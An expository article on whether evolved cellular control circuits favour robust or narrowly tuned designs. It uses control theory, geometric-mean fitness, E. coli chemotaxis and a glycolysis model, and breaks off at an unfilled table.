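# Robustness and efficiency in evolved biological regulation: hard limits, hedged designs and tuned optima

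## Feedback, cost and selection: what the question means

Living cells keep their internal chemistry within workable limits while the food, temperature and acidity around them change. They do this with regulatory circuits, networks of molecules that respond to a change by altering the cell's activity. Engineers build circuits for the same purpose in aircraft and power grids, and biologists analyse the natural ones with mathematics borrowed from engineering, called control theory. Cells' circuits, however, evolved by natural selection, in which heritable variants arise at random and those that leave more descendants become common. Any circuit uses energy and material, and protection against one kind of trouble often increases exposure to another. An evolved circuit therefore reflects some balance between these demands. The question is whether selection tends to produce designs that work tolerably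 across many conditions, or designs that fit one condition closely and do badly outside it.

### Two organisms and a little cell biology

Most of the evidence comes from two single-celled organisms. *Escherichia coli* is a bacterium that lives in the mammalian gut, and *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, or baker's yeast, is a fungus whose cells have a nucleus, as animal and plant cells do. Both multiply fast and survive freezing, so an experimenter can change a gene, track the effects over hundreds of generations and compare the descendants with their thawed ancestors.

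A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for a protein. The enzyme RNA polymerase copies the gene into messenger RNA, a step called transcription, and ribosomes build the protein from that copy. Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. Some, called enzymes, speed up chemical reactions. Others sense signals, transport molecules, or bind to DNA and raise or lower the transcription of particular genes. A protein can control its own gene or another, so genes and proteins can form circuits.

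All of this takes resources. Cells break down food such as glucose to make ATP, a small molecule that carries energy to wherever the cell needs it, and building proteins uses a lot of ATP and raw material. In *Surviving heat shock*, El-Samad, Kurata and colleagues explain that *E. coli* needs enough heat-protective proteins to survive, but that every surplus copy is a burden.

Biologists usually measure a microbe's fitness by its growth rate. Small differences in growth compound over generations. If one strain leaves 1% more descendants per generation than its rival, the ratio of the first strain to the second increases about 145-fold in 500 generations. Growth is only part of fitness, since a cell must also survive periods without growth, but it is the easiest part to measure in the laboratory.

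### Feedback and the sensitivity function

A home heating system has every part of a control system. The owner chooses a set point, say 20 °C. A thermometer measures the room temperature, and the thermostat calculates the error, which is the gap between the measurement and the set point, and adjusts the furnace to reduce it. This is feedback control, which measures the result of a process and acts to correct it. Open-loop control does not check the result, so the owner would fix the furnace at an output that gives 20 °C on an average day. A cold night is a disturbance, an influence that pushes the temperature away from the set point. Feedforward control measures the disturbance directly and acts before it affects the result, for example by turning up the furnace when an outdoor thermometer shows a drop in temperature. It can act earlier than feedback, but it corrects only for the disturbances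 it measures, so a system relying on the outdoor thermometer would not correct for an open window.

How much feedback helps depends on the loop gain L, the amplification of a signal after one trip round the loop. Take a thermostat that answers each degree of error with enough heat to warm the room by 9 degrees, so that L = 9, and a night that would cool an uncontrolled room by 10. The room settles where the remaining error e satisfies e = 10 − 9e, which is 1 degree. Feedback has shrunk the disturbance tenfold. The general factor is the sensitivity function,

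S = 1/(1 + L),

which Khammash (2016), in *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness*, applies to electronic amplifiers and gene circuits alike. The last degree of error disappears only if the controller adds up the error over time and keeps correcting until the error is zero. Engineers call that integral feedback. It can produce perfect adaptation, the return of an output exactly to its earlier level while the stimulus that disturbed it persists.

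S depends on how fast the disturbance varies, because heat takes time to reach the room. The delay hardly matters against a cold night, but it does if a draught comes and goes every twenty minutes and the radiators take ten minutes to respond. The extra heat then arrives just when the draught has stopped, so the correction pushes the temperature the wrong way and L is in effect negative. At L = −0.5, S is 2, so feedback doubles the disturbance. As L approaches −1, S grows without bound and the temperature starts to oscillate by itself. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, list such oscillations among the risks of feedback, along with sensor noise.

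### Robustness, efficiency and hard limits

Robustness means keeping a function despite changes in the environment or in the system's own parts, so the word means little until one names both the function and the change. Khammash gives the example of a gene whose protein represses its own transcription. In his model, a 1% rise in the rate of expression raises the protein level by 1% without this feedback and by about 0.22% with it. But with feedback, the level also depends on how sharply the repression sets in, and a 1% change in that steepness shifts the level by about 2%. The feedback therefore makes the circuit robust to changes in expression rate but fragile to changes in steepness. This is useful if expression rates differ from cell to cell while the steepness, which depends on how the protein molecules bind to one another, stays constant. Measurements in living cells fit this view. *Quantification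 of Microbial Robustness in Yeast* reports that robustness is specific to a function and that a strain has no single value of it.

Efficiency means achieving a function with little energy, protein or circuit complexity. The evidence that it conflicts with robustness is mixed. *Debunking the idea of biological optimisation*, an opinion article, claims that "high robustness is incompatible with high efficiency". *Performance and robustness analysis reveals phenotypic trade-offs in yeast* reports that robustness fell as the yields of ethanol and biomass rose, but increased with growth rate. Yield is closer to efficiency than growth rate is, so the first finding gives the claim some support. Because of the second, the results do not show that robustness always reduces performance. The paper's explanation is that evolution selected for growth rate in many environments and seldom for yield, which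 is plausible, but a correlation cannot establish it.

Models of gene circuits are similarly divided. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in the Robustness of Biological Systems with Feedback Regulation*, asked of five small circuits whether one could reduce the sensitivity to two biochemical parameters at once. In three circuits nothing stood in the way. In the other two, one of them the self-repressing gene, less sensitivity to one parameter meant more to another. (The absence of a trade-off is not yet robustness. A self-activating gene, which is among the three, always amplifies changes in the strength of its feedback.)

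Trade-offs of this sort belong to a particular design. Turn up the gain of a simple thermostat and the room stays closer to 20 °C on cold nights but swings more after each draught; a cleverer controller may improve on both counts. A hard limit is a much stronger thing, a bound that no controller of a stated class can beat, however complex it is. The best-known example, Bode's integral formula, concerns S:

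∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω ≥ 0

Here ω is the frequency of the disturbance. The logarithm is negative where feedback shrinks disturbances and positive where it enlarges them, so suppression at some frequencies requires at least as much amplification, in total, at others. The formula covers linear controllers that cannot foresee the future and that keep the system stable, provided that the loop's response dies away fast enough at high frequencies. *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency* (Chandra, Buzi and Doyle, 2011), a study of how cells break down sugar, distinguishes a formula that holds only for the simple feedback in its model from bounds that hold for any linear controller, however complex, acting at the same point.

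A hard limit applies only to the class of systems for which it was proved. *Frequency Domain Properties and Fundamental Limits of Buffer-Feedback Regulation in Biochemical Systems* (2018) proves that a buffer, a reserve that takes up a substance when its level rises and releases it when its level falls, lowers the value of Bode's integral. Khammash gives the example of the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Design teams from several companies looked for a controller that would meet the robustness specifications, and none found one. A conventional airframe would have made good designs much easier to find. Whether a hard limit shaped a biological circuit therefore depends on which controllers the proof covers and whether the cell could have changed the system being controlled instead.

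### Hedged designs and narrowly tuned optima

A narrowly tuned optimum is a design that performs close to the best possible in one condition and markedly worse outside it. A hedged design gives up some performance in the most common condition to avoid large losses in others. *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes* describes such strategies as competitively inferior in moderate conditions but better able to cope with extremes. To tell the two designs apart, we can measure how close an organism comes to the best performance attainable in its usual condition and how much performance it loses when conditions change. If an organism does well on both measures, the trade-off was never severe. Doing badly on both suggests either an accident of history or that we have misidentified the organism's usual condition.

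Neither measurement is easy. To find the best attainable performance, experimenters have to vary the trait, for instance by forcing cells to make more or less of a protein, or let the population keep evolving and see whether it improves. The environment also matters, because a strain of gut bacteria that looks wasteful in a flask of glucose may be close to ideal in the gut.

A trait can sit away from its apparent peak simply because mistakes in one direction do more harm than mistakes in the other. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018) call this insurance in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*. Their example is the small bird in winter, which stores more fat when temperatures vary more. Too little fat can kill it overnight, while a little too much only makes it slower to escape a predator, so storing extra gives the best result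 on average. Selection can also favour bet hedging, which reduces how much a lineage's growth varies between periods but lowers its arithmetic mean.

### Geometric-mean fitness

The explanation is that growth multiplies. As Stearns (2000), in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, puts it, a type that does twice as well as the average in one generation and three times as well in the next has done six times as well over both, not five. What sets a lineage's long-run growth in a changing environment is therefore its geometric-mean fitness, the average multiplication factor per period. For two equally frequent conditions this is the square root of the product of the two factors. Consider two types of cell:

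| Type | Factor in condition 1 | Factor in condition 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | 1,000 cells after ten periods of each condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.77 | 6 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.16 | about 20,100 |

A dies out and B grows, even though A has the higher average. One period in condition 2 cuts A to a fifth, and a period in condition 1 only triples what is left.

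The arithmetic mean correctly gives the expected size of an A population, which grows over twenty periods in random order by a factor of 1.6²⁰, or about 12,000. But more than a quarter of that expected size comes from one outcome, twenty periods of condition 1 in a row, which has a probability of about one in a million. In about three-quarters of cases, A ends up smaller than it began. *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment* (Lewontin and Cohen, 1969) states the general result that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its extinction becomes almost certain.

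This result depends on all the A cells meeting the same condition at the same time. If half of them met each condition in every period, the lineage would multiply by 1.6 each time and outgrow B. A lineage can therefore hedge in two ways. In conservative bet hedging, each individual does moderately well across conditions, as B does. In diversifying bet hedging, individuals with the same genes differ from one another, so that no single condition harms them all.

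Stearns traces the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 considered a merchant with 10,000 rubles' worth of goods at sea. Five ships in a hundred sink, so the expected loss is 500 rubles, and insurance costs 800. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should still buy the insurance if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles.

The geometric mean also has limits as a guide. Stearns notes that a risk-prone type can outcompete a cautious one for hundreds or even thousands of generations when bad periods are mild or very rare. In *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) simulated populations of 100 individuals and held the geometric mean at 0.95, so all of them would eventually die out. Populations whose growth varied more were still more likely to survive to generation 100. Whether the geometric mean is above or below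 1 determines if a lineage grows or declines in the long run, but it does not rank lineages by their chances of surviving for a given time.

### Forced, favoured or left over

Even after measurements show that a circuit is hedged or narrowly tuned, there are three competing explanations for why. A hard limit may have forced the design, because no circuit of its class could do otherwise. Selection may have favoured it over possible alternatives. Or the design may have persisted through chance and history, because no better variant ever arose, the gain was too small for selection to act on, or other parts of the cell came to depend on the old arrangement.

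These explanations call for different evidence. A claim that a feature is forced requires a proof that covers the circuits a cell could build, and a single working counterexample would refute it. A claim that the feature was selected requires evidence that altered cells do worse in conditions like those their ancestors met. Chance and history become the more likely explanation when altered cells do just as well or better. More than one explanation can apply, since a limit may determine which combinations of robustness and efficiency are possible while selection or accident determines which one a species ends up with.

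Chandra and colleagues argue that the oscillations that sometimes appear when cells break down sugar are a necessary consequence of the trade-offs, rather than purposeful or an evolutionary accident. They consider an accident less likely because the pathway is common to organisms from bacteria to humans and has presumably been under intense selection. This argument is weaker than it looks, since an early accident on which everything later came to depend would be just as widespread. The mathematical bounds are stronger support, but they apply to real cells only as far as the model does. Even a proof that oscillation is unavoidable in some circuit would not explain how the circuit became so elaborate, and researchers dispute whether such complexity exists for the sake of robustness.

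## Bacterial chemotaxis: integral feedback and what it leaves unprotected

*E. coli* swims towards food, a behaviour called chemotaxis, using one of the best-understood circuits in biology. That circuit contains the standard example of integral feedback in a living cell. Each cell has several flagella, long filaments that motors turn like propellers. When the motors turn counter-clockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, so its next run starts in a random direction. The cell cannot steer towards an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate, but it tumbles less often while the concentration is rising. This lengthens its runs up the gradient, so it gradually drifts that way.

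### From receptor to motor

An *E. coli* cell is too short to gain much from the difference in concentration between its two ends, so it responds to changes over time as it swims. Receptors in its membrane bind attractant outside the cell and form complexes inside it with CheA, a kinase (an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to proteins). Active CheA passes phosphate to a small messenger protein, CheY, which diffuses to the motors and makes them turn clockwise, so more CheA activity means more tumbling. Attractant lowers CheA's activity, so less CheY carries phosphate and the run continues. Another protein, CheZ, removes the phosphate from CheY, so tumbling drops soon after CheA's activity does.

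Two slower enzymes adjust the receptors. CheR adds small chemical tags called methyl groups, and CheB removes them. Methylation raises a receptor's activity, so it can offset the effect of attractant. After a sudden addition of aspartate, cells almost stop tumbling, but over the next several minutes they return to their old tumbling frequency even though the aspartate is still there. Without this adaptation, a cell that had swum into a rich patch would keep suppressing its tumbles and could hardly respond to a further rise in attractant. Mello and Tu, in *Perfect and near perfect adaptation in a model of bacterial chemotaxis*, note that biologists generally credit accurate adaptation with keeping the circuit sensitive across five orders of magnitude of concentration.

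### Why the activity returns to its old level

Early models could reproduce exact adaptation only if their reaction rates had precisely matched values. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, found an arrangement that needs no such matching. They assumed that CheR works at a constant rate r, however active the receptors are, and that CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors. If A is the fraction of receptors that are active and m is the average level of methylation, then

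dm/dt = r − bA,

where b measures the strength of CheB. Methylation stops changing only when A = r/b. The concentration of attractant does not appear in this expression, so the activity must return to the same value at every concentration.

If r = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the set point is 0.33. When attractant lowers the activity to 0.1, CheB removes methyl groups at a rate of only 0.03 while CheR still adds them at 0.1, so methylation rises until the activity returns to 0.33. A cell with 50% more CheR has r = 0.15 and a set point of 0.5, and its activity returns to 0.5 just as exactly after attractant lowers it. The extra CheR changes the level to which the cell adapts but not the precision of adaptation.

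If we write A* for the set point r/b, the equation becomes dm/dt = b(A* − A). Methylation changes at a rate proportional to the error, A* − A, so its level is a running total of past errors. This mechanism, called integral feedback, works as long as the receptors still have free methylation sites and CheB, at full activity, can remove methyl groups faster than CheR adds them.

Suppose instead that CheB acted on all receptors, active or not. The equation would become dm/dt = r − bm, and methylation would settle at r/b. The system would adapt only if attractant changed the enzymes' rates, and so this ratio, by exactly the right amount. For example, if activity is proportional to methylation and attractant halves the activity at a given methylation level, r/b has to double. If it rises by only 80%, activity settles 10% too low. The match has to hold at every attractant concentration, and a mutation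 that changes how strongly attractant affects either enzyme would spoil it.

Real enzymes follow the simple equation only approximately, so Barkai and Leibler also simulated a more detailed model with a dozen parameters. They took a circuit that adapted perfectly and randomly raised or lowered every parameter by a factor of two. More than 80% of the altered circuits still came within 15% of perfect adaptation, but the time they took to adapt varied a great deal.

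### Changing the protein levels

Alon, Surette, Barkai and Leibler tested the prediction in living cells in 1999. They tracked swimming *E. coli* by video, added enough aspartate to saturate the response, and waited for the tumbling frequency to settle. They measured precision as the steady frequency without aspartate divided by the steady frequency with it, so exact adaptation gives 1.

They deleted the gene for CheR and put back a copy whose expression they could control with a chemical. As CheR rose from about 0.4 to 6 times its normal level, the adaptation time fell from 23 minutes to about 1, and the steady tumbling frequency roughly tripled. Adaptation stayed exact within experimental error, even at about 50 times the normal level. The simple equation explains why adaptation was faster. Saturating attractant drives A close to zero, which leaves CheB with almost nothing to act on. Methylation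 then rises at the rate r, which is higher in a cell with more CheR, so that cell recovers sooner.

The other proteins gave the same picture:

| Protein changed | Level relative to normal | Tumbles per second | Adaptation time (minutes) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.44 | 10 | 0.98 ± 0.05 |
| CheB | 0.4 | 0.66 | 7 | 0.98 ± 0.12 |
| CheB | 12 | 0.14 | 15 | 1.09 ± 0.11 |
| CheY | 0.2 | 0.24 | 11 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |
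| CheZ | 0 | 1.6 | 10 | 1.1 ± 0.14 |
| Two receptors, CheR, CheB, CheY and CheZ together | 5 | 0.30 | 3 | 1.04 ± 0.07 |

The tumbling frequency varies more than tenfold across the table, but the precision of adaptation hardly changes. CheA also attaches phosphate to CheB, which makes CheB work faster, and many biologists had thought that this feedback loop produced exact adaptation. In a further strain, Alon's group replaced CheB with a version that lacks the part to which the phosphate attaches, and the cells still adapted, with a precision of 0.90 ± 0.13. This result is good evidence against the older explanation and is compatible with Barkai and Leibler's, although it does not show directly that CheB does not act on inactive receptors.

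The circuit is robust in one respect and exposed in two others. Experiments give some support to the idea that selection protected the property that mattered, exact adaptation. Mutants that lack both CheR and CheB adapt only partially and follow gradients very poorly, even though they tumble at nearly the normal frequency. Strains with exact adaptation but an abnormal tumbling frequency do about as well as normal cells. However, Alon and colleagues confirmed this second point for their own strains on soft agar plates, a single environment. In *Steady-state running rate sets the speed and accuracy of accumulation*, Voliotis, Rosko and colleagues (2022) fitted a model to their own measurements and found that the steady state affects how fast and how accurately a population gathers. Integral feedback does not protect the steady state from changes in protein levels. Alon's group also allowed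 that exact adaptation might be a side effect of selection for something else, such as the circuit's amplification.

### Is integral feedback the only way?

In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000), Yi, Huang and colleagues showed that integral control is built into the Barkai-Leibler model. They also made the much stronger claim that any robust form of perfect adaptation requires integral control "in some form". Co-author John Doyle, a mathematician, told Quanta Magazine (2019) that the proof "is an old theorem in control theory".

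For linear systems, the sensitivity function shows why. A lasting error disappears only if the loop gain is infinite for constant disturbances. Feedback proportional to the error has a finite gain, so it always leaves some error, as the thermostat did. Feedback on the error's rate of change does nothing once the error is constant. Feedback on the accumulated error keeps growing for as long as any error remains. Xiao and Doyle state the equivalence for a large class of nonlinear systems too in *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks*.

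The argument assumes, among other things, that the circuit is stable and that the stimulus stays constant after it changes. The second assumption fails when a cell swims up a gradient, because the concentration keeps rising. Methylation lags behind, so the activity stays below its set point throughout the climb, and this error lengthens the run. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes the loop as measuring the rate of change and smoothing out rapid noise, with the activities of CheR and CheB setting the amount of smoothing. The adaptation time is therefore also the length of the cell's memory, and the circuit does not protect it.

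The argument also applies only if adaptation is robust. A circuit can adapt without feedback if the stimulus both raises and lowers the output by separate routes. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* mentions this arrangement, called an incoherent feedforward loop, as an alternative mechanism. The two effects have to cancel at every stimulus concentration, and they no longer do if anything changes how one of them depends on the stimulus.

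The assumption that I find weakest in the biological argument is that adaptation has to be perfect.

A feedback loop with a gain of 49 would leave 2% of the disturbance uncorrected. Alon's measurements had errors of 5 to 14 percentage points, so they could not distinguish such a loop from one that adapts perfectly. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that cells may manage well enough without it.

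Mello and Tu model the phosphate reactions that Barkai and Leibler left out, and they drop the assumption that CheR always works at full speed, which they call questionable. Perfect adaptation in their model requires six conditions, some of them demanding. For instance, the ratio between the working speeds of CheB and CheR has to be the same at every level of methylation. A cell is unlikely to meet all six exactly. But when Mello and Tu relaxed some of the conditions, adaptation often stayed nearly perfect, partly because protein abundances and reaction speeds differ so widely. Near-perfect adaptation occupies a much larger region of their parameter space than perfect adaptation does, so it probably explains more of the robustness in real cells.

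In some experiments, cells adapted imprecisely to serine, another amino acid, and settled at a lower tumbling frequency than before. Alon's group saw exact adaptation to serine and pointed out that the earlier work had used a different buffer solution. Serine attracts *E. coli* despite the reported imprecision. The theorem requires integral feedback only if a cell needs exact adaptation, and nobody has shown that *E. coli* does.

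### What the response might be best at

If no limit forced the design, selection may have favoured it, and theorists have tried to work out why. They usually start from the response function, which describes how a brief pulse of attractant changes the tumbling rate over the following seconds. In *E. coli* the pulse first suppresses tumbling and later increases it. When the two effects are equal in size, they cancel under constant attractant, and the cell adapts perfectly.

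In *Bacterial strategies for chemotaxis response*, Celani and Vergassola argue that this response is a maximin strategy, which guarantees the highest minimum uptake of attractant across all possible attractant fields. On this account, adaptation evolved to cope with unpredictable surroundings rather than to let the cell respond over a wide range of concentrations. The response would then be an extreme hedged design.

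But natural selection does not always follow the maximin rule. Say one response keeps a lineage the same size in every field, while another doubles it in 99 periods out of 100 and shrinks it by 10% in the other. The first is better under the maximin rule because its worst outcome is less bad. But selection favors the second, because its geometric-mean fitness per period is about 1.98, compared with 1 for the first. The maximin account holds only if bad fields are common or nearly lethal, and biologists know little about the fields that *E. coli* meets in nature.

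A rival explanation also fits the measured response. Clark and Grant (2005), in *The bacterial chemotactic response reflects a compromise between transient and steady-state behavior*, distinguish the short-run task of climbing gradients from the long-run task of gathering at the peaks. The response function that is best for one task is poor for the other. When Clark and Grant optimised the function for both tasks together, they obtained one close to the measured function. Their explanation involves a compromise between two ordinary tasks, with no worst case. Since both theories lead to much the same response, its shape is not evidence for one over the other.

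Godány, Khatri and Goldstein (2017), in *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments*, compared strategies by simulating a bacterium in a one-dimensional world where peaks of attractant rise and fall at random. They counted a strategy as fit if the bacterium quickly collected a fixed amount of attractant. One alternative to the *E. coli* strategy was a "speculator", which compares the present concentration with a long-term average. It tumbles, and so stays put, when the present concentration is above the average, and swims away when conditions decline. A bacterium using the *E. coli* strategy stays closer to the top of a peak but is slower to leave one that is shrinking. The two strategies did almost equally well in a world with many slowly changing peaks, and the *E. coli* strategy was fitter everywhere else in the tested range.

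These results favour the *E. coli* strategy more than the tie suggests, but they do not confirm the maximin account. Godány and colleagues re-optimised each strategy for each world, whereas the maximin claim concerns a single fixed response that must work in all of them. They also found that the speculator's behaviour closely matches that of the bacterium *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* when it grows in air. They call this strong evidence that the species uses the speculator strategy, but it seems weaker than that because they adjusted five parameters to fit one curve.

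The benefit of adaptation may depend on how sensitive the sensor is. Soyer and Goldstein (2011), in *Evolution of response dynamics underlying bacterial chemotaxis*, simulated bacteria that follow a moving patch of attractant. With an insensitive sensor, the best response was to tumble more wherever attractant was plentiful, without adapting, while with a sensitive sensor the adaptive response of *E. coli* performed best. At intermediate sensitivity, a mixture of the two performed well, so evolution could have moved from the simple response to the adaptive one in small steps. Integral feedback would then have become advantageous only after the receptors had improved.

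### How close the cells come to the physical limit

Attractant molecules reach a cell at random, which limits how accurately even a perfect detector could measure their concentration. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, conclude that *E. coli* operates far from this limit, although many biophysicists had believed for nearly fifty years that it came close.

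They measured performance as an information rate, the amount of information per second that a cell's internal activity carries about whether the concentration is rising or falling. In a gradient a centimetre long, a typical cell gets about 0.01 bits per second, so it needs a hundred seconds to gather one bit, enough to answer a single yes-or-no question. Earlier work by the same group had shown that cells climb almost as fast as this much information allows, so the remaining question is why they get so little.

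The researchers held cells in a tiny flow chamber and exposed them to small step increases and decreases in aspartate. Fluorescent tags on CheY and CheZ showed how CheA's activity responded and how much it fluctuated when the aspartate level was constant. From these measurements and recordings of free swimmers, they calculated how much information the activity carries and how much the arriving molecules could have supplied. The ratio of the first to the second was at most about 0.014 in very shallow gradients. It rose to about 0.1 in steeper ones, but only because a perfect detector gains little from a stronger signal once the signal is clear. Even the best 5% of cells seem to remain far from the limit, and most of the noise comes from inside the cell.

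A cell can climb a gradient without judging its direction correctly in each run. Its errors average out over many runs, so it only has to be right slightly more often than wrong. The older belief that the machinery is nearly optimal goes back to Berg and Purcell, who calculated that a cell must count molecules for slightly less than a typical run to determine the direction. Their condition amounts to a signal-to-noise ratio above 5.3, but Mattingly and colleagues simulated *E. coli*-like cells that climbed a gradient at a ratio of 0.15.

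This is a serious problem for the claim that evolution pushes sensory systems to the limits of physics. *E. coli* looks almost perfect in how well it uses the information it has, but it falls short of the limit set by the available molecules by a factor of ten to a hundred or more. Any claim that a sensory system is near-optimal therefore needs to specify which limit it refers to.

The design may still be good, because better sensing may conflict with other needs. The cell has to work across a wide range of concentrations, and at high concentrations its response weakens while its internal noise does not. Several types of receptor share one array, so each produces a weaker response. Amplification may also use energy. Or the cell may have little need for better sensing, since *E. coli* migrating in groups create gradients so steep that a crude sensor may suffice. Mattingly and colleagues suggest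 narrowing down these explanations by looking at individual cells in a genetically identical population. If even one cell came near the limit, the parts could not be the obstacle, and energy use or competing tasks would have to explain why the others fall short.

### Identical genes, different swimmers

Genetically identical cells differ most visibly in the properties that integral feedback leaves unprotected. Barkai and Leibler's model has about 10,000 receptor complexes per cell but only 200 molecules of CheR. Chance variation in such a small number shifts both the set point and the adaptation time, while adaptation stays precise. The model also predicts that the set point and adaptation time should vary together, as experimenters had already observed in 1976. Single cells also vary over time. Park and colleagues (2010), in *Interdependence of behavioural variability*, recorded individual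 motors and found that the fluctuations before a stimulus predict the response to it.

Frankel and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptability of non-genetic diversity in bacterial chemotaxis*, asked whether this variety could be useful. They fitted a model of the circuit to single-cell measurements, then simulated cells with different protein levels searching for food or settling near a source. Different environments favoured different tumbling behaviour and adaptation times. A population facing a mixture of environments, with limited time to navigate each, would ideally contain a mixture of cells, which is a form of diversifying bet hedging. The benefit depends on how performance translates into survival, because a slight trade-off in swimming performance becomes a severe trade-off in fitness if only the best navigators reproduce.

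The arrangement of the genes may keep this variety within safe bounds. Cells switch on several chemotaxis genes together, so the amounts of the proteins tend to rise and fall together. Their ratios vary less than their amounts, and few cells end up only running or only tumbling. Mutations in the control of these genes could widen or narrow the spread, which would let selection act on diversity itself. Frankel and colleagues predict this and propose experiments to test it. Until experiments show that populations evolve a different spread in different environments, the variety could equally be noise that does too little harm for selection to remove.

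## Glycolysis: why an efficient energy supply tends to oscillate

Glycolysis is the chain of reactions in which cells break down glucose and make ATP. In the 1960s biochemists found that the levels of its intermediate products in yeast can rise and fall in a regular rhythm, even under constant conditions. *Emergence of collective oscillations in adaptive cells* puts the period at 30 to 40 seconds in whole cells and two minutes or more in extracts of broken ones. Chandra and colleagues explain the rhythm as a side effect of controlling a process that needs its own product to run. Their model is small enough to work through by hand, and it yields a hard limit on how steady such an energy supply can be.

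### Spending ATP to make ATP

Some intermediates in glycolysis hold more energy than glucose, so the cell has to use energy before it can gain any. For each molecule of glucose, the early enzymes use two molecules of ATP and the later ones make four. A process that consumes some of its own product to run is called autocatalytic. *Linear Control Analysis of the Autocatalytic Glycolysis System* (Chandra, Buzi and Doyle, 2009) compares glycolysis to a power plant whose machinery runs on the plant's own output.

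Autocatalysis makes control difficult in two ways. First, if ATP falls and nothing intervenes, the early steps slow down because they need ATP, the later steps receive less material, and ATP falls further. Second, speeding up the early steps when ATP is low worsens the shortage before relieving it, because those steps consume ATP immediately, while the later steps produce it only after the material has passed down the chain.

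The main point of control is phosphofructokinase (PFK), an early enzyme that consumes ATP. ATP also binds to a separate site on PFK and inhibits it, so the enzyme slows down when ATP is plentiful. ATP likewise inhibits pyruvate kinase (PK), which makes ATP near the end of the pathway, but most models leave this inhibition out.

### A model with two variables

Chandra and colleagues reduce the pathway to the ATP level, y, and a single pool of intermediates, x. PFK fills the pool at a rate v₁ and PK empties it at a rate v₂:

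dx/dt = v₁ − v₂

dy/dt = −q·v₁ + (q + 1)·v₂ − (1 + δ)

v₁ = 2yᵃ/(1 + y²ʰ), v₂ = 2kx/(1 + y²ᵍ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q | ATP spent early in the chain for each ATP gained overall; 1 in glycolysis |
| a | How steeply PFK's rate rises with ATP as a raw material; usually taken as 1 |
| h | How strongly ATP inhibits PFK |
| k | How fast the intermediates turn into ATP; higher with more, or more efficient, enzymes |
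| g | How strongly ATP inhibits PK |
| δ | Change in the cell's demand for ATP, as a fraction of normal demand |

In these units, the normal ATP level and the normal demand both equal 1, so one unit of time is how long the cell normally takes to use as much ATP as it holds.

Suppose that demand rises by δ and stays there. Once the pool x has stopped changing, v₁ equals v₂, and the second equation reduces to v₁ = 1 + δ. PFK has to run exactly as fast as the cell uses ATP. Near the normal level, a small change Δy in ATP changes v₁ by (a − h)Δy, because extra ATP speeds PFK up as a raw material and slows it down as an inhibitor. Setting this equal to δ gives the steady-state error:

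|Δy/δ| = 1/(h − a)

With a = 1, the error is 1 when h is 2, 1/2 when h is 3 and 1/3 when h is 4. At h = 3, a 10% rise in demand lowers ATP by about 5%. Stronger inhibition gives a steadier supply, but it needs an enzyme that binds ATP very tightly or responds very sharply, and such enzymes take more of the cell's resources to make.

Stability sets a stricter limit. Small errors die away only if h is greater than a, since otherwise a fall in ATP would slow its own replacement. They must also die away faster than the early spending feeds them. When ATP is one unit too low, PFK runs faster by h − a and spends q(h − a) of extra ATP straight away. Two effects damp the error. Intermediates drain into ATP at the rate k, and PK, freed from some of its inhibition, contributes g(1 + q). The pathway is stable if

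0 < h − a < (k + g(1 + q))/q.

When q = a = 1, k = 3 and g = 0, the right-hand side is 3, so the pathway reaches its limit at h = 4 and ATP begins to oscillate by itself. The steady-state error cannot fall to 1/3 without setting off this oscillation. Raising g to 1 moves the limit on h to 6 and lets the error approach 1/5.

This is the conflict between robustness and efficiency in its simplest form. To hold ATP steadier against changes in demand, the cell must raise k, which takes more or better enzyme, or raise g, which takes a more complex PK. A lower q would also help, and with q = 0 the upper limit on h disappears, but the chemistry of the pathway sets q, so a cell can hardly tune it.

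### A limit for every linear controller

In the model so far, PFK responds in a fixed way to the present ATP level. A cell might do better by also using past levels. Integral feedback, for instance, would remove the steady-state error. Chandra and colleagues therefore asked what any linear controller could achieve if it senses ATP, acts on PFK, follows the same rule at all times and uses only present and past measurements.

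The answer depends on two rates. One of them, z = k/q, describes how fast the pathway pays back its investment. If PFK speeds up exponentially at the rate z, the ATP returning from earlier investments exactly covers the growing outlay, and the ATP level does not respond at all. A controller that works through PFK has no influence on ATP at this rate. The other rate, p, is the speed at which an error in ATP grows when ATP does not inhibit PFK. It is the positive root of

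s² + [k + g + q(a + g)]s − ka = 0.

However complex the controller, the sensitivity function S must reach at least

|(z + p)/(z − p)|

at some frequency. The closer p comes to z, the faster errors grow relative to the pathway's ability to correct them, and the higher the peak.

The proof extends S from steadily oscillating disturbances to growing ones, each described by a complex number s. At s = z control has no effect, so S = 1. At s = p the uncontrolled pathway responds without bound but the controlled one does not, so S = 0. Multiplying S by (s + p)/(s − p) cancels this zero and leaves the peak unchanged, because the factor has size 1 for every steady oscillation. At s = z the product equals (z + p)/(z − p). By the maximum modulus theorem of complex analysis, a function of this kind is never larger inside its region than on the edge, which here consists of the steady oscillations. The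 peak of S therefore cannot be lower than (z + p)/(z − p).

Setting q = a = 1, k = 3 and g = 0 gives z = 3, p ≈ 0.65 and a bound of 1.55. The table compares this bound with the peaks that the model's own fixed feedback produces.

| k | g | h | Steady-state error | Peak of S with fixed feedback | Lower bound for any controller in the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
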